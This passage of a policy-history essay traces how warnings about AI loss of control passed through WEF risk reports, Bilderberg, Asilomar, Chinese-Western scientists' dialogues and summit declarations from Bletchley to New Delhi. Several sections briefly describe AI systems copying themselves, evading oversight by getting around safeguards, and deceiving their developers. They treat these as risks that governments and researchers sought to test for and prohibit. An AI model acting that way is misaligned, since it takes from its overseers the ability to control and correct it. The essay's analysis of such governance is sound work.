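In their endnotes, Davis and Philbeck cited Bostrom's book and Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter than Us*, which was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to AI safety. They used both to support a much milder point than the books make, that it is dangerous to depend entirely on AI decisions that people don't fully understand. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (2017), an extract from the same edition, describes the 2015 report as having highlighted "ethical dilemmas" in fields such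 as AI and biotechnology, although the Forum had called some of those risks "existential" in 2015.

Davis and Philbeck saw that governance would be hard, because regulators could hardly make rules for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, and it might be beyond their control by the time it appeared. They gave two examples of a response: an American policy guide for automated vehicles, and the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, IBM, Facebook and Amazon had formed in 2016. They ended by calling for trust in AI systems to ensure that AI stays within the boundaries people set, but trust doesn't keep a system within those boundaries, and people may trust one that has already crossed them.

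### From "AI weeds" to "AI in charge"

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018) describes ten possible "future shocks". In one, simple algorithms called "AI weeds" multiply out of control and slowly choke the internet. The Forum explicitly offered this as an alternative to a superintelligence that takes control from humans. It compared the problem to plastic in the ocean, which nobody in particular is responsible for removing.

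This scenario still involves a loss of control, though a much smaller one, since people can no longer track the code they have made. Yet the WEF called for a "robust and enforceable regulatory framework" to deal with it, which was more than it had demanded for superintelligence a year earlier. It may be easier to recommend enforceable rules against a nuisance that hurts nearly every business than against a danger that comes from a few companies' most valuable products.

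In the report's opening chapter, the World Economic Forum discussed technology mainly as a source of automation, inequality and cyberattacks. Asked which risks were most closely connected, respondents most often paired the adverse effects of technology with unemployment. The summary of the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) mentions one kind of AI misuse, designing more potent cyberattacks. In the preface to the 2020 edition, the Forum called the world "ill-positioned" to deal with the spread of AI, which it mentioned alongside the overuse of antibiotics. *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), a summary by Marsh McLennan, the insurance broker and consultancy that helps produce the report, refers to "technological governance deficits", a phrase that could describe almost any problem with any technology.

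The word "existential" returned in January 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and the Bletchley Park summit. In the preface to that year's edition, the World Economic Forum asked whether an "arms race" in experimental technologies would "present existential threats to humanity". *Global Risks 2034*, the edition's chapter on the long term, suggests that AI ranked high among risks for the next ten years because of the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of its risks. This was the Forum's guess, because it had not asked respondents for their reasons.

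The WEF later summarised its 2024 section "AI in charge" as being about market concentration, inequality between those who own AI and those who don't, and the use of AI in geopolitical and military conflict. Despite the title, all of these are concerns about which people are in charge. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the WEF's work on AI, also gave priority to market concentration in the WEF's *Global Cooperation* (2024). He cited governments' work on AI as an example to build on, naming the UN's advisory group on AI and the Bletchley declaration.

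Some of the remedies proposed in 2024 were more concrete than earlier ones. According to Marsh's *Economic uncertainty and development in decline*, the report recommended international agreements on the use of AI in decisions about conflict, and digital literacy campaigns against false information. Both address what people do with AI and would not help with a system that its own operators could not control.

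### Jobs first in 2026

The World Economic Forum returned to the subject in January 2026 with a section called "AI at large", because it said AI had changed from a frontier technology into "a systemic force". The section's opening summary lists three dangers. Productivity and unemployment could rise together, so that owners and highly skilled workers prosper while others fall behind. People could lose their sense of purpose and stop agreeing on facts. Military AI could escalate conflicts quickly and perhaps by accident. The summary does not mention loss of control, the supposed ultimate threat.

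It appears in two paragraphs of the main text, near the end of a part about meaning and purpose. The table shows roughly how much space each danger gets, excluding introductions and captions, and the remedy that most closely matches it in the WEF's closing list of "actions for today".

| Danger | Approximate length | Nearest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 620 words | Reskilling, incentives for new jobs, monitoring of the labour market, social protection |
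| Loss of purpose, with mental and physical health | 390 words | Investment in "civic, psychological and cultural infrastructure" |
| Disinformation | 140 words | Public awareness and education |
| Loss of control | 140 words | None specific to it |
| Military use, and weapons in the hands of small groups | 540 words | Minimum safety, transparency and ethics standards |

The WEF cited two forecasts about jobs. Its own *Future of Jobs Report* projected a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. The other forecast was more pessimistic: AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years. The WEF cited the news site Axios for this, without mentioning that the warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The WEF was especially concerned about professionals, who have "political voice, media access, and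 higher expectations of security". If they lose their jobs, it warned, they could form "a powerful, angry, political force" in cities that now depend on knowledge work.

In this part, the WEF described even general intelligence mainly as an economic event. It wrote that if AI approached general intelligence, whole categories of work could face automation and societies might have months rather than years to adapt. In 2015, the same prospect led Petermeier and Russell to ask whether anyone could stop such a system.

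In the section about purpose, the WEF discussed whether people living on a basic income would find meaning in their lives, whether AI companions increase loneliness, and how much water data centres use. On disinformation, it observed that politicians will be able to dismiss any real scandal as a deepfake. The section's summary uses the word "alignment" for people's agreement on "objective facts", not for the goals of machines.

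In the 2026 account, humans lose control through "a creeping, structural shift of power from humans to AI" as systems take over more functions. Unlike the 2015 account, it doesn't require superintelligence or a misaligned goal. Suppose a bank lets AI decide on loans, a ministry lets it draft regulations, and a newspaper lets it choose the stories. Each handover may be sensible, since the AI is faster and cheaper. But after enough of them, people have little influence left over the economy, politics or culture, and nobody can identify when they gave it up.

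The WEF took this argument from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper's subtitle contains the phrase "systemic existential risks", but the WEF left out the word "existential". The WEF also added a second mechanism, citing the research institute RAND, in which companies that use AI to develop better AI may stop understanding their own systems, and progress may become too fast for regulators.

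The military part gives the most detail about how AI could cause harm. In one scenario, an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, the other side's AI responds, and a war begins before any leader can intervene. The WEF also expected small groups to use AI to design biological weapons. It said armed forces are unlikely to slow down because each fears that its rivals will move first, so they deploy systems before testing them properly.

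### Do the remedies fit the dangers?

The recommended actions fit job loss fairly well. Retraining and social protection are the usual responses to unemployment, and the WEF argued plausibly that each year of delay makes them more expensive. But the WEF had also warned that inequality would harden without new frameworks for "taxation, redistribution and rapid reskilling", and its recommended actions include reskilling and help for the unemployed but not taxation. Taxation would probably cost the WEF's corporate partners more than the other measures, though its omission from a short list is weak evidence that the WEF left it out for that reason.

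The WEF contradicted itself, or nearly did, on military AI. It judged that sufficient international norms and ways of verifying them were unlikely to be in place in time, then recommended minimum standards that would require cooperation "similar to that for nuclear or bioweapons safeguards". The WEF was honest about how hard the task is, but its recommendation would be more useful if it included a first step, such as which governments should begin talks and about which systems.

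The gap is widest for loss of control. The WEF had named two causes, the gradual transfer of functions to AI and the use of AI to develop AI. Governments could address these by reserving certain decisions for people or inspecting how companies automate their research. They could also fund work on alignment, or require proof that operators can shut a system down. The WEF recommended none of these measures. Its minimum standards are meant particularly for "military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems", which might include an AI that runs a welfare office but don't clearly include AI research inside companies. This omission has become more serious since the WEF wrote, because by December 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

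If people lose influence because nobody needs their work, reskilling that keeps them employed should preserve some of that influence. But the WEF didn't make this argument, and as Petermeier and Russell had pointed out in 2015, retraining can't help for long if AI is also better at the new jobs.

In the same report, just before the section on AI, the WEF suggested that leading powers agree to ban the use of quantum computers for mass decryption and cyberattacks, and wrote that a "quantum non-proliferation treaty with mutual verification" might be necessary. This is evidence against the possible explanation that a forum of executives avoids talk of treaties and bans. The WEF was evidently willing to suggest prohibitions, at least for a technology that was much less widespread than AI and that fewer companies depended on.

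The WEF may also be recommending what experts agree on, and they don't agree on how to keep control of advanced AI. This explanation has some merit, because a minister can order a familiar measure such as a retraining programme, but nobody can order a solution to alignment. Still, the WEF could have called for work on Russell's research proposal, which it had already printed in 2017, or on rival proposals, without deciding which would succeed.

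The list of advisers is a more convincing explanation. For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum thanked a 25-member advisory board that included the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, the historian Niall Ferguson, the legal scholar Nita Farahany and the futurist Amy Webb, as well as executives from Zurich and Marsh. None of the 25 is known mainly for research on alignment. The Forum also thanked more than 70 members of its network of chief risk officers. Most came from banks, insurers, energy companies and other large firms, some came from international organisations, and none came from a leading AI developer. People in these jobs can pay for training or plan for a cyberattack, but they have little influence over how a laboratory builds its models.

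In 2015 Russell and his allies wrote or advised on the text, and Russell could use an interview to press for early talks between governments. In 2026 AI safety research appeared mainly in the report's endnotes. Besides Kulveit and colleagues, the WEF cited *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the French Center for AI Safety's survey of AI dangers, but only to support a sentence about the use of AI in the war in Ukraine.

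The WEF accepted the critics' most alarming conclusion but recommended little that would change how companies develop AI. This resembles the absorption that Graz described, but it may not have been deliberate. A small team that had to cover 33 risks, advised mostly by people who manage risks other than AI, could have produced the same text without trying to protect anyone.

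## Who meets and who writes the guidance: closed meetings and expert councils

Few of the advisers behind the 2026 Global Risks Report worked on AI. At Bilderberg, by contrast, the heads of leading AI companies have spent days in private with ministers and security officials. AI companies have also helped write guidance for governments through the WEF's expert councils. AI safety researchers have held their own invitation-only meetings, which produced more explicit warnings.

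### AI at Bilderberg

The table covers every Bilderberg meeting since 2015 that had AI in the title of a published topic. Its last column gives only examples, because the participant lists also include investors, software executives and researchers.

| Meeting | Wording of the topic | AI company leaders on the list (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, Telfs-Buchen | "Artificial intelligence" | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Eric Schmidt (Google) |
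| 2018, Turin | "Artificial intelligence" | Demis Hassabis |
| 2019, Montreux | "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" | Satya Nadella (Microsoft) |
| 2023, Lisbon | "AI" | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis, Satya Nadella |
| 2024, Madrid | "State of AI" and "AI Safety" | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis, Arthur Mensch (Mistral AI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) |
| 2025, Stockholm | "AI, Deterrence and National Security" | Satya Nadella, Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
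| 2026, Washington | "AI" | Demis Hassabis, Arthur Mensch, Jack Clark, Mira Murati (Thinking Machines Lab) |

AI was not a topic in 2016, when the nearest was "Technological innovation" (Bilderberg Meetings, 2016), or in 2017. The pandemic prevented meetings in 2020 and 2021. AI was also missing from the 14 topics in news aktuell's press release for the 2022 meeting, *68th Bilderberg Meeting to take place 2* (2022), but the *List of Participants* (2022) for that meeting includes Sam Altman. He therefore had access to ministers and bankers six months before ChatGPT made his company famous, and before the agenda item on AI.

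The wording of Bilderberg's AI topics mostly follows debates already under way. Ethics was on the agenda at Montreux a week after the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI. "AI Safety" appeared at Madrid about a week after the Seoul summit. The 2025 topic combined AI with deterrence four months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. If Bilderberg had been setting the agenda, some of these topics should have appeared before governments acted. The 2015 topic is the best candidate for an early one, since few governments had an AI policy then, but AI safety researchers had already held a widely reported conference.

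Separate agenda topics without "AI" in their titles also covered some of the seven risks, including jobs, disinformation and war. Bilderberg Meetings' *The 65th Bilderberg Meeting to take place from 1* (2017) lists "Jobs, income and unrealised expectations" and "The war on information". Euronews' *World's powerful convene for secretive Bilderberg meeting* (2018) reports that the 2018 agenda included "The future of work" and "The 'post-truth' world" alongside artificial intelligence. Bilderberg Meetings' *67th Bilderberg Meeting to take place 30 May* (2019) lists "The Weaponisation of Social Media". No title in these years referred to the power of AI companies, whose leaders were among the guests.

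Bilderberg Meetings' *70th Bilderberg Meeting to take place 30 May* (2024) used the phrase "AI Safety", which appeared in no other year's releases. Loss of control may have come up under that heading. Besides the four company heads in the table, the Bilderberg Meetings list for Madrid names Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI who had become one of the most prominent scientists to warn about loss of control. He was the only academic computer scientist on the list, and he was leading the scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The officials included the head of America's cybersecurity agency, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, NATO's secretary general and four European commissioners.

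Mark Carney, who attended the Madrid meeting as chair of an investment firm, became prime minister of Canada in 2025, and Friedrich Merz, who also attended, became chancellor of Germany. A steering committee that is good at spotting future leaders can introduce them to AI executives before they take office. But people of that rank also meet AI executives in many other places, so their later policies are poor evidence of what they learned at Bilderberg.

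### What the secrecy hides

The published documents don't show who spoke about AI safety at the Madrid meeting, for how long, or what position they took. The session could have been about losing control of AI, terrorists using it, or whether safety rules would hold Europe back. Bilderberg uses the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat the arguments they heard, but few say anything in public.

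The mirror site that hosts the *2025 Bilderberg Meeting Participant List* (2025) also offers thousands of pages of internal correspondence and meeting reports from earlier decades. But Bilderberg Meetings stated in 2017 that "no minutes are taken and no report is written". If that is accurate and still the practice, historians will have no official record of what the guests said about AI.

Even the lists of names are incomplete. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, attended in 2025 but was not listed. Other attendees are more open. The Finnish president's office announced his trip in advance, in *President Stubb to visit Washington, D.C* (2026), and described the meeting as a place for "informal and confidential exchange".

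The secrecy matters most when officials attend while working on a related law. Three European commissioners attended the Bilderberg Meeting in Lisbon in May 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act. One of them, Didier Reynders, was responsible for a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI. The European Parliament's written question *Is the participation of three commissioners in the 2023 Bilderberg Meeting compatible* (2023) asked the Commission what the commissioners had discussed and how it would influence EU politics. Their attendance alongside AI executives doesn't show that anyone discussed either law. The Commission did not withdraw the liability proposal until 2025, after Reynders had left office.

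Dates can sometimes rule out a claim that a meeting led to a policy. In April 2024, seven weeks before the Bilderberg meeting in Madrid, the Canadian government promised 50 million Canadian dollars for an AI safety institute. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, attended the meeting and launched the institute that November. The claim that the meeting led to the institute fails the hoop test because the government had already committed to funding it.

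There is better evidence that the technology industry has a say in who gets invited. Schmidt, the investor Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir have all sat on the steering committee, which chooses the guests. Friedman (2026) reported in *California funding pours into Bilderberg despite tech elites fleeing the state* that Californian technology billionaires had supplied most of the group's recent American donations. That excludes European money, and donors don't necessarily choose the topics, but the funding makes it unsurprising that AI companies are so well represented.

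A state forum can bring the same people together with less secrecy. Before the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the French president's office released a list of executives that included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The conversations there were also mostly private, but governments at a G7 summit issue texts that outsiders can compare with what the companies wanted.

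### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute's founders include Jaan Tallinn of CSER and the physicist Max Tegmark. Around 80 people attended, including Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The organisers kept journalists out and used the Chatham House Rule, so in that respect the conference was no more open than Bilderberg.

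Unlike Bilderberg, it produced an open letter. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. Russell, Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey wrote an accompanying paper that turned this goal into research questions, such as how engineers can prove that a system meets its specification, how they can check that the specification is the right one, and how people can keep control of a system after it has started to run.

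The letter also led to research funding. Musk gave 10 million dollars, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about 7 million to 37 research projects, with a contribution from the foundation Open Philanthropy. This is the clearest effect of any meeting in this section, because the donation, the grant competition and the awards are all on record. The funding gave academics a reason to work on a subject that many of their colleagues had considered science fiction, but it did not require anything of companies or governments.

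The WEF's 2015 report, which included Russell's warning about misaligned goals, came out in the same month as the letter. Hassabis attended Bilderberg five months later, when AI was on the agenda. The same few people were taking the idea to research meetings, Davos and Bilderberg over the same period, rather than it spreading from one to the next.

Two years later the institute invited over 100 people to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. It chose the site because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms, after pausing some of their own experiments. In 1976 America's National Institutes of Health used their recommendations as the basis of its rules for the researchers it funded.

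The 2017 meeting produced 23 principles. The organisers collected proposals beforehand, had small groups revise them, and kept only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. Several principles concern severe danger. In these, the signatories called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, strict control of AI systems that can improve or copy themselves, and cooperation among developers so that they don't cut corners on safety. The signatories included Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI.

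California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risk from AI, in a 2018 resolution, five years before the Bletchley Park summit. The resolution created no duties, budget or office. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who took part at Asilomar, ran the WEF's work on AI in San Francisco for several years, which makes her a documented link between the safety meetings and the WEF.

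By 1975 the biologists had already stopped some experiments, and a public funder could enforce their recommendations by withholding grants. The Asilomar AI principles had neither advantage. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted them in an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The institute complained that the planning and care the principles called for was "not happening". It was using its own text as evidence that agreement on principles had not been enough.

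### Scientists from China and the West

Bilderberg has put China on its agenda in most recent years, but its participants come from Europe and North America. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Bengio, Russell and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023. Others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

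Their statements make more specific demands than the Asilomar principles. At Ditchley Park the participants asked governments to require registration of the most powerful models, and called for at least a third of AI research and development spending to go to safety. In Beijing they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, whoever builds it. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their own developers about such abilities. Later statements dealt mainly with verification, or how one country can check that another is keeping its promises.

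The first meeting took place two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio went on to lead the report that the summit commissioned. He and his colleagues therefore had direct access to governments. Governments that took their policy from one of the statements are much harder to find. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies at the Seoul summit made a similar-sounding promise to define thresholds of intolerable risk, but Anthropic had already published a policy based on thresholds in September 2023, before the dialogues began.

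Campaigners used the idea of red lines more visibly. In September 2025 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI who had signed the Beijing statement, backed a public appeal for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. So the dialogues helped supply a vocabulary that scientists from rival countries had accepted. This has some diplomatic value, because an official who proposes a red line can't easily claim that the other side's scientists oppose it.

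### The WEF's councils and centres

The WEF has organised its own experts into councils since 2008. By the mid-2010s it had one on AI and robotics, with Russell as vice-chair. Such councils met once or twice a year, wrote short papers and suggested subjects for Davos. They had no staff of their own to follow up on recommendations with government ministries.

In 2016 the WEF announced a more practical body, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, at the Presidio, a former army base in San Francisco. Companies and governments lent it employees as fellows, who drafted guidance and then looked for a government willing to try it. Companies therefore gave the WEF labour as well as money. Governments in other countries later set up affiliated centres.

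The best example of the method is advice for public bodies on buying AI. The British government's Office for AI worked on it with the centre and published it as official guidelines in June 2020. Under the guidelines, officials should assess the quality and possible bias of the data before inviting bids, ask suppliers how their systems reach decisions, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The WEF published a longer toolkit for other countries the same month. The route from forum to government is documented in this case because the Office and the centre wrote the guidelines together. The guidelines dealt with bias and opacity, at a time when loss of control hardly featured in British policy. They had no legal force, and the government's adoption of them doesn't show how many purchasing officers followed them.

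In 2019 the WEF added a set of councils with higher-ranking members. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, chaired the one on AI. Russell, who had told the WEF in 2015 and again in 2017 that the main problem was control, remained involved. His best-known project for the AI council, led with the economist Daniel Susskind, was about what a good economy would look like if that problem had been solved and machines could do most human work. Their 2021 report took the possibility of very capable AI seriously, but examined it as a question of jobs and purpose.

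The AI Governance Alliance followed in June 2023 and soon had members from more than 200 organisations, including AI developers, other companies, universities and governments. It divided its work among groups on safe systems, responsible use and regulation. It published its first papers in January 2024, in collaboration with IBM and Accenture. Both companies sell AI services, and Accenture's chief executive sits on the WEF's board.

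### The path of the Presidio recommendations

The alliance grew out of a meeting that the WEF's centre held with the non-profit AI Commons at the Presidio in April 2023. More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society attended. In June the WEF published their 30 recommendations on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

About half of the 30 recommendations concern the development and release of models. These include paying attention to human values, testing systems rigorously, using varied teams to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), and making AI-generated content traceable. Others deal with intellectual property, international standards, public understanding and access for poorer countries. One recommendation combines "alignment" with public participation. None is devoted to loss of control, although the Future of Life Institute's letter had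 brought that danger to the front pages a month before the meeting. A pause is not among the recommendations either.

No government is known to have adopted the list, though parts of it resemble later rules. The WEF recommended that companies tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires this, but the European Commission had already included the requirement in its April 2021 draft. The WEF also recommended labelling synthetic content, but China had already introduced rules on this in January 2023.

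In July 2023, a month after the WEF recommended red-teaming, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their systems tested this way before release. The timing makes the case for WEF influence slightly stronger for red-teaming, but a shared source is more likely, since some of the same firms were involved in both the recommendation and the promise. The White House had also announced a public red-teaming exercise in early May, before the WEF's recommendation, and the companies were already doing such tests themselves.

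The clearest result of the recommendations was therefore the alliance itself, which adopted them as its starting point. Its 2024 "Presidio AI Framework" explains in more detail who should be responsible for safety as a model passes from its developer to the companies that adapt it and the people who use it. It recommends adding safeguards early, because a flaw in a widely used model spreads to every product built on it. This is sensible engineering advice that companies may well follow, but by late 2026 there was no clear case of a law taking its content from the framework.

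### Companies at the drafting table

Critics complain that councils like these let companies write their own rules. The WEF's guidance lends some support to this criticism, since nothing in it would require a company to abandon a product. But nobody has published the drafts, so we can't tell whether company members removed anything stronger.

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, many of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, gave a rare account of the drafting in a newspaper article in April 2019. He and a colleague had been assigned to draw up "red lines", and their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. Metzinger wrote that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" and that the final text, which he called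 "ethics washing", contained no prohibitions.

Metzinger was a disappointed participant, and others in the group may remember it differently. His account is still better evidence than a list of members, because he described a specific change and said who wanted it. Companies could soften the group's advice, but they couldn't stop legislators from returning to at least one of the deleted items. Five years later, after elected politicians had taken over, the AI Act banned social scoring. It exempted military AI and contains no general ban on systems that escape human control.

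Defenders of the councils reply that rules written without the companies would be poorly informed. This argument was fairly weak in 2015, when university researchers understood the best systems about as well as anyone. It is much stronger now, because the most capable models cost more to train than any university can afford, and only their developers can examine the training data, the internal tests and the failures that never became public. A regulator who knows none of this could easily require useless tests and overlook necessary ones.

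But a company can share what it knows without choosing the wording. Drug companies must give regulators their trial results, and the regulators decide whether to approve the drug. Companies' knowledge is therefore a better reason to require disclosure than to give them a seat on the drafting committee. It also doesn't explain why these companies were chosen. IBM and Accenture know a great deal about how businesses use AI, but neither was a leading developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) when they helped the WEF with its papers.

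Another reply is that companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped to write. Asilomar is a fair test of this, because heads and leading scientists of AI companies supported its principles against cutting corners in a race. A little over six years later, the organisers publicly asked the same industry to stop racing. The Asilomar text mentions existential risk explicitly, so company participation did not make it timid about the danger, but it gave no one the power to check whether the signatories kept their word. The scientists at Ditchley Park did ask governments for compulsory registration of frontier models, but they had no such models themselves.

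## How AI risks passed from forums into government agreements

Governments adopted their first joint standard on AI in 2019, and it barely covered severe risks. The subject became prominent in 2023 and 2024, then disappeared from the declarations of the next two AI summits. In late 2026 the British government was trying to bring it back.

### The OECD, the G20 and Hiroshima

In May 2019 the members of the OECD and six other countries adopted principles for trustworthy AI. They wanted AI systems to respect human rights, treat people fairly and be "robust, secure and safe", so that the systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk" even when someone misuses them. They also promised workers a fair transition as AI changed the labour market. A month later the G20 adopted almost the same text, which brought in China and Russia.

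The OECD's AI principles were easy to agree to because a government could sign them without deciding how much risk is unreasonable or who should measure it. The principles themselves created no duties, but the OECD set up an observatory to track national AI policies, and EU legislators later drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for the AI Act.

The G7 was much more specific in 2023. Its leaders met in Hiroshima six months after the release of ChatGPT and began the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They asked companies to check whether their models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether models could copy themselves or train other models. That last item put loss of control into an intergovernmental text, which is step three on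 the scale of uptake.

The seven companies that promised the White House red-teaming in July 2023 also agreed to examine whether their models could copy themselves or "self-replicate". The G7 used nearly the same phrase, including the quotation marks. Earlier that year, OpenAI had asked ARC Evals, a small non-profit group of safety researchers, to test whether its GPT-4 model could do this. The idea of testing for self-replication apparently went from researchers to a company, then to the White House, then to the G7, and no private forum appears in that chain.

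The OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code in 2025, but reporting is voluntary too.

### Catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park

Britain devoted its summit in November 2023 to frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the EU divided the main dangers into "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, so the two leading AI powers had now accepted a text that mentioned alignment, less than nine years after Russell explained it in the WEF's report. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

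The signatories were vaguer about remedies. They encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about dangerous capabilities and resolved to support scientific research on frontier safety. On the second day, a smaller group met without China to discuss testing. According to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

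Besides Bengio's scientific report, Britain obtained published safety policies from leading companies and launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do research, according to an official account published by the UK Parliament. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023, with 100 million pounds in funding, before it announced the summit. Britain's interest in testing AI therefore predated the summit, but the summit gave the new institute publicity and foreign partners. Misuse and loss of control had reached step four, because a funded public body was now working on them.

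### Bletchley against the campaigners' benchmark

Some campaigners had defined success in writing beforehand. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which first appeared in October 2023, described three possible outcomes. Andrea Miotti runs Control AI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most advanced systems.

- **Insufficient:** governments endorse voluntary measures, leave companies to police themselves and let them keep building larger models.
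- **Adequate:** everyone present acknowledges that further frontier development poses a risk of human extinction. They agree in principle to limit it, to require proof of safety in advance and to work towards an international regime.
- **Excellent:** world leaders agree that there should be concrete limits, commit to ending the race to build human-level AI and recognise the urgency of creating an international regulator.

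By this benchmark Bletchley was insufficient. It came closest to "adequate" in its description of the danger, since the signatories accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe without anyone intending it. But they did not mention extinction, although the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had told the UN in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Without the early drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether Britain proposed similar language for the declaration.

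Campaigners proposed much stricter rules on training than the American government adopted. Miotti wanted a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, except in a single international laboratory. GPT-4, which was already on sale, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the proposed cap, according to an estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered companies to notify the American government of training runs above 10^26 operations, 100 times Miotti's cap. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

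Miotti also objected to the safety policies that Britain had persuaded companies to publish. These policies let a company keep building until tests show that its model is dangerous, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant must first show that the plant is safe. The company also decides how to respond to a bad result. This is a strong objection, and the declaration does not address it.

However, none of the benchmark's three outcomes includes a national body with its own scientists and access to unreleased models, though that was probably the summit's most lasting result. Miotti's standard was also so demanding that almost anything 28 governments could have agreed on in 2023 would have failed it. But he published it in advance, so nobody can accuse him of changing it after the summit.

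### Thresholds at Seoul

Governments described severe AI risks in more detail at the Seoul summit in May 2024 than at any other summit in the series. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative gave the examples of a model that might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and one that might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or undergoing "autonomous replication and adaptation" without permission.

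That last phrase is a technical term that ARC Evals, since renamed METR, had introduced the year before. Officials are very unlikely to have come up with it independently, so it is the best evidence in these texts that AI safety researchers supplied the wording, either directly or through the staff of the new institutes.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China attended the session but did not join the agreement (MLex, 2024), although it had signed the vaguer text at Bletchley.

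The ten countries that had discussed testing at Bletchley, together with the EU, backed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The statement led to a network of national safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025). The statement contains no thresholds and does not mention catastrophe, weapons or loss of control. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They also took up subjects neglected at Bletchley, including market concentration, AI's effect on jobs, and its energy use. The new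 bodies covered similar subjects: a platform for AI in the public interest, a network of observatories on work, and an observatory on energy.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, but their complaints were nearly opposite. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A British spokesperson said the statement did too little about national security. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the discussion of risks had been sidelined.

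A year later both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations supported it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The text is mostly about access to AI, skills, science and economic growth. In the paragraph on security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, and "risk" and "safety" do not occur.

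The table follows the seven AI risks through six texts. "Yes" means that governments named the risk, at least briefly.

| AI risk | G20, 2019 | G7 code, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes | No | No | Skills only | Yes | Skills only |
| Disinformation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and rights abuses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
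| Misuse | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Military use | No | No | No | No | A mention of humanitarian law | No |
| Concentration of power | No | No | No | No | Market concentration | Access to AI only |
| Loss of control | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

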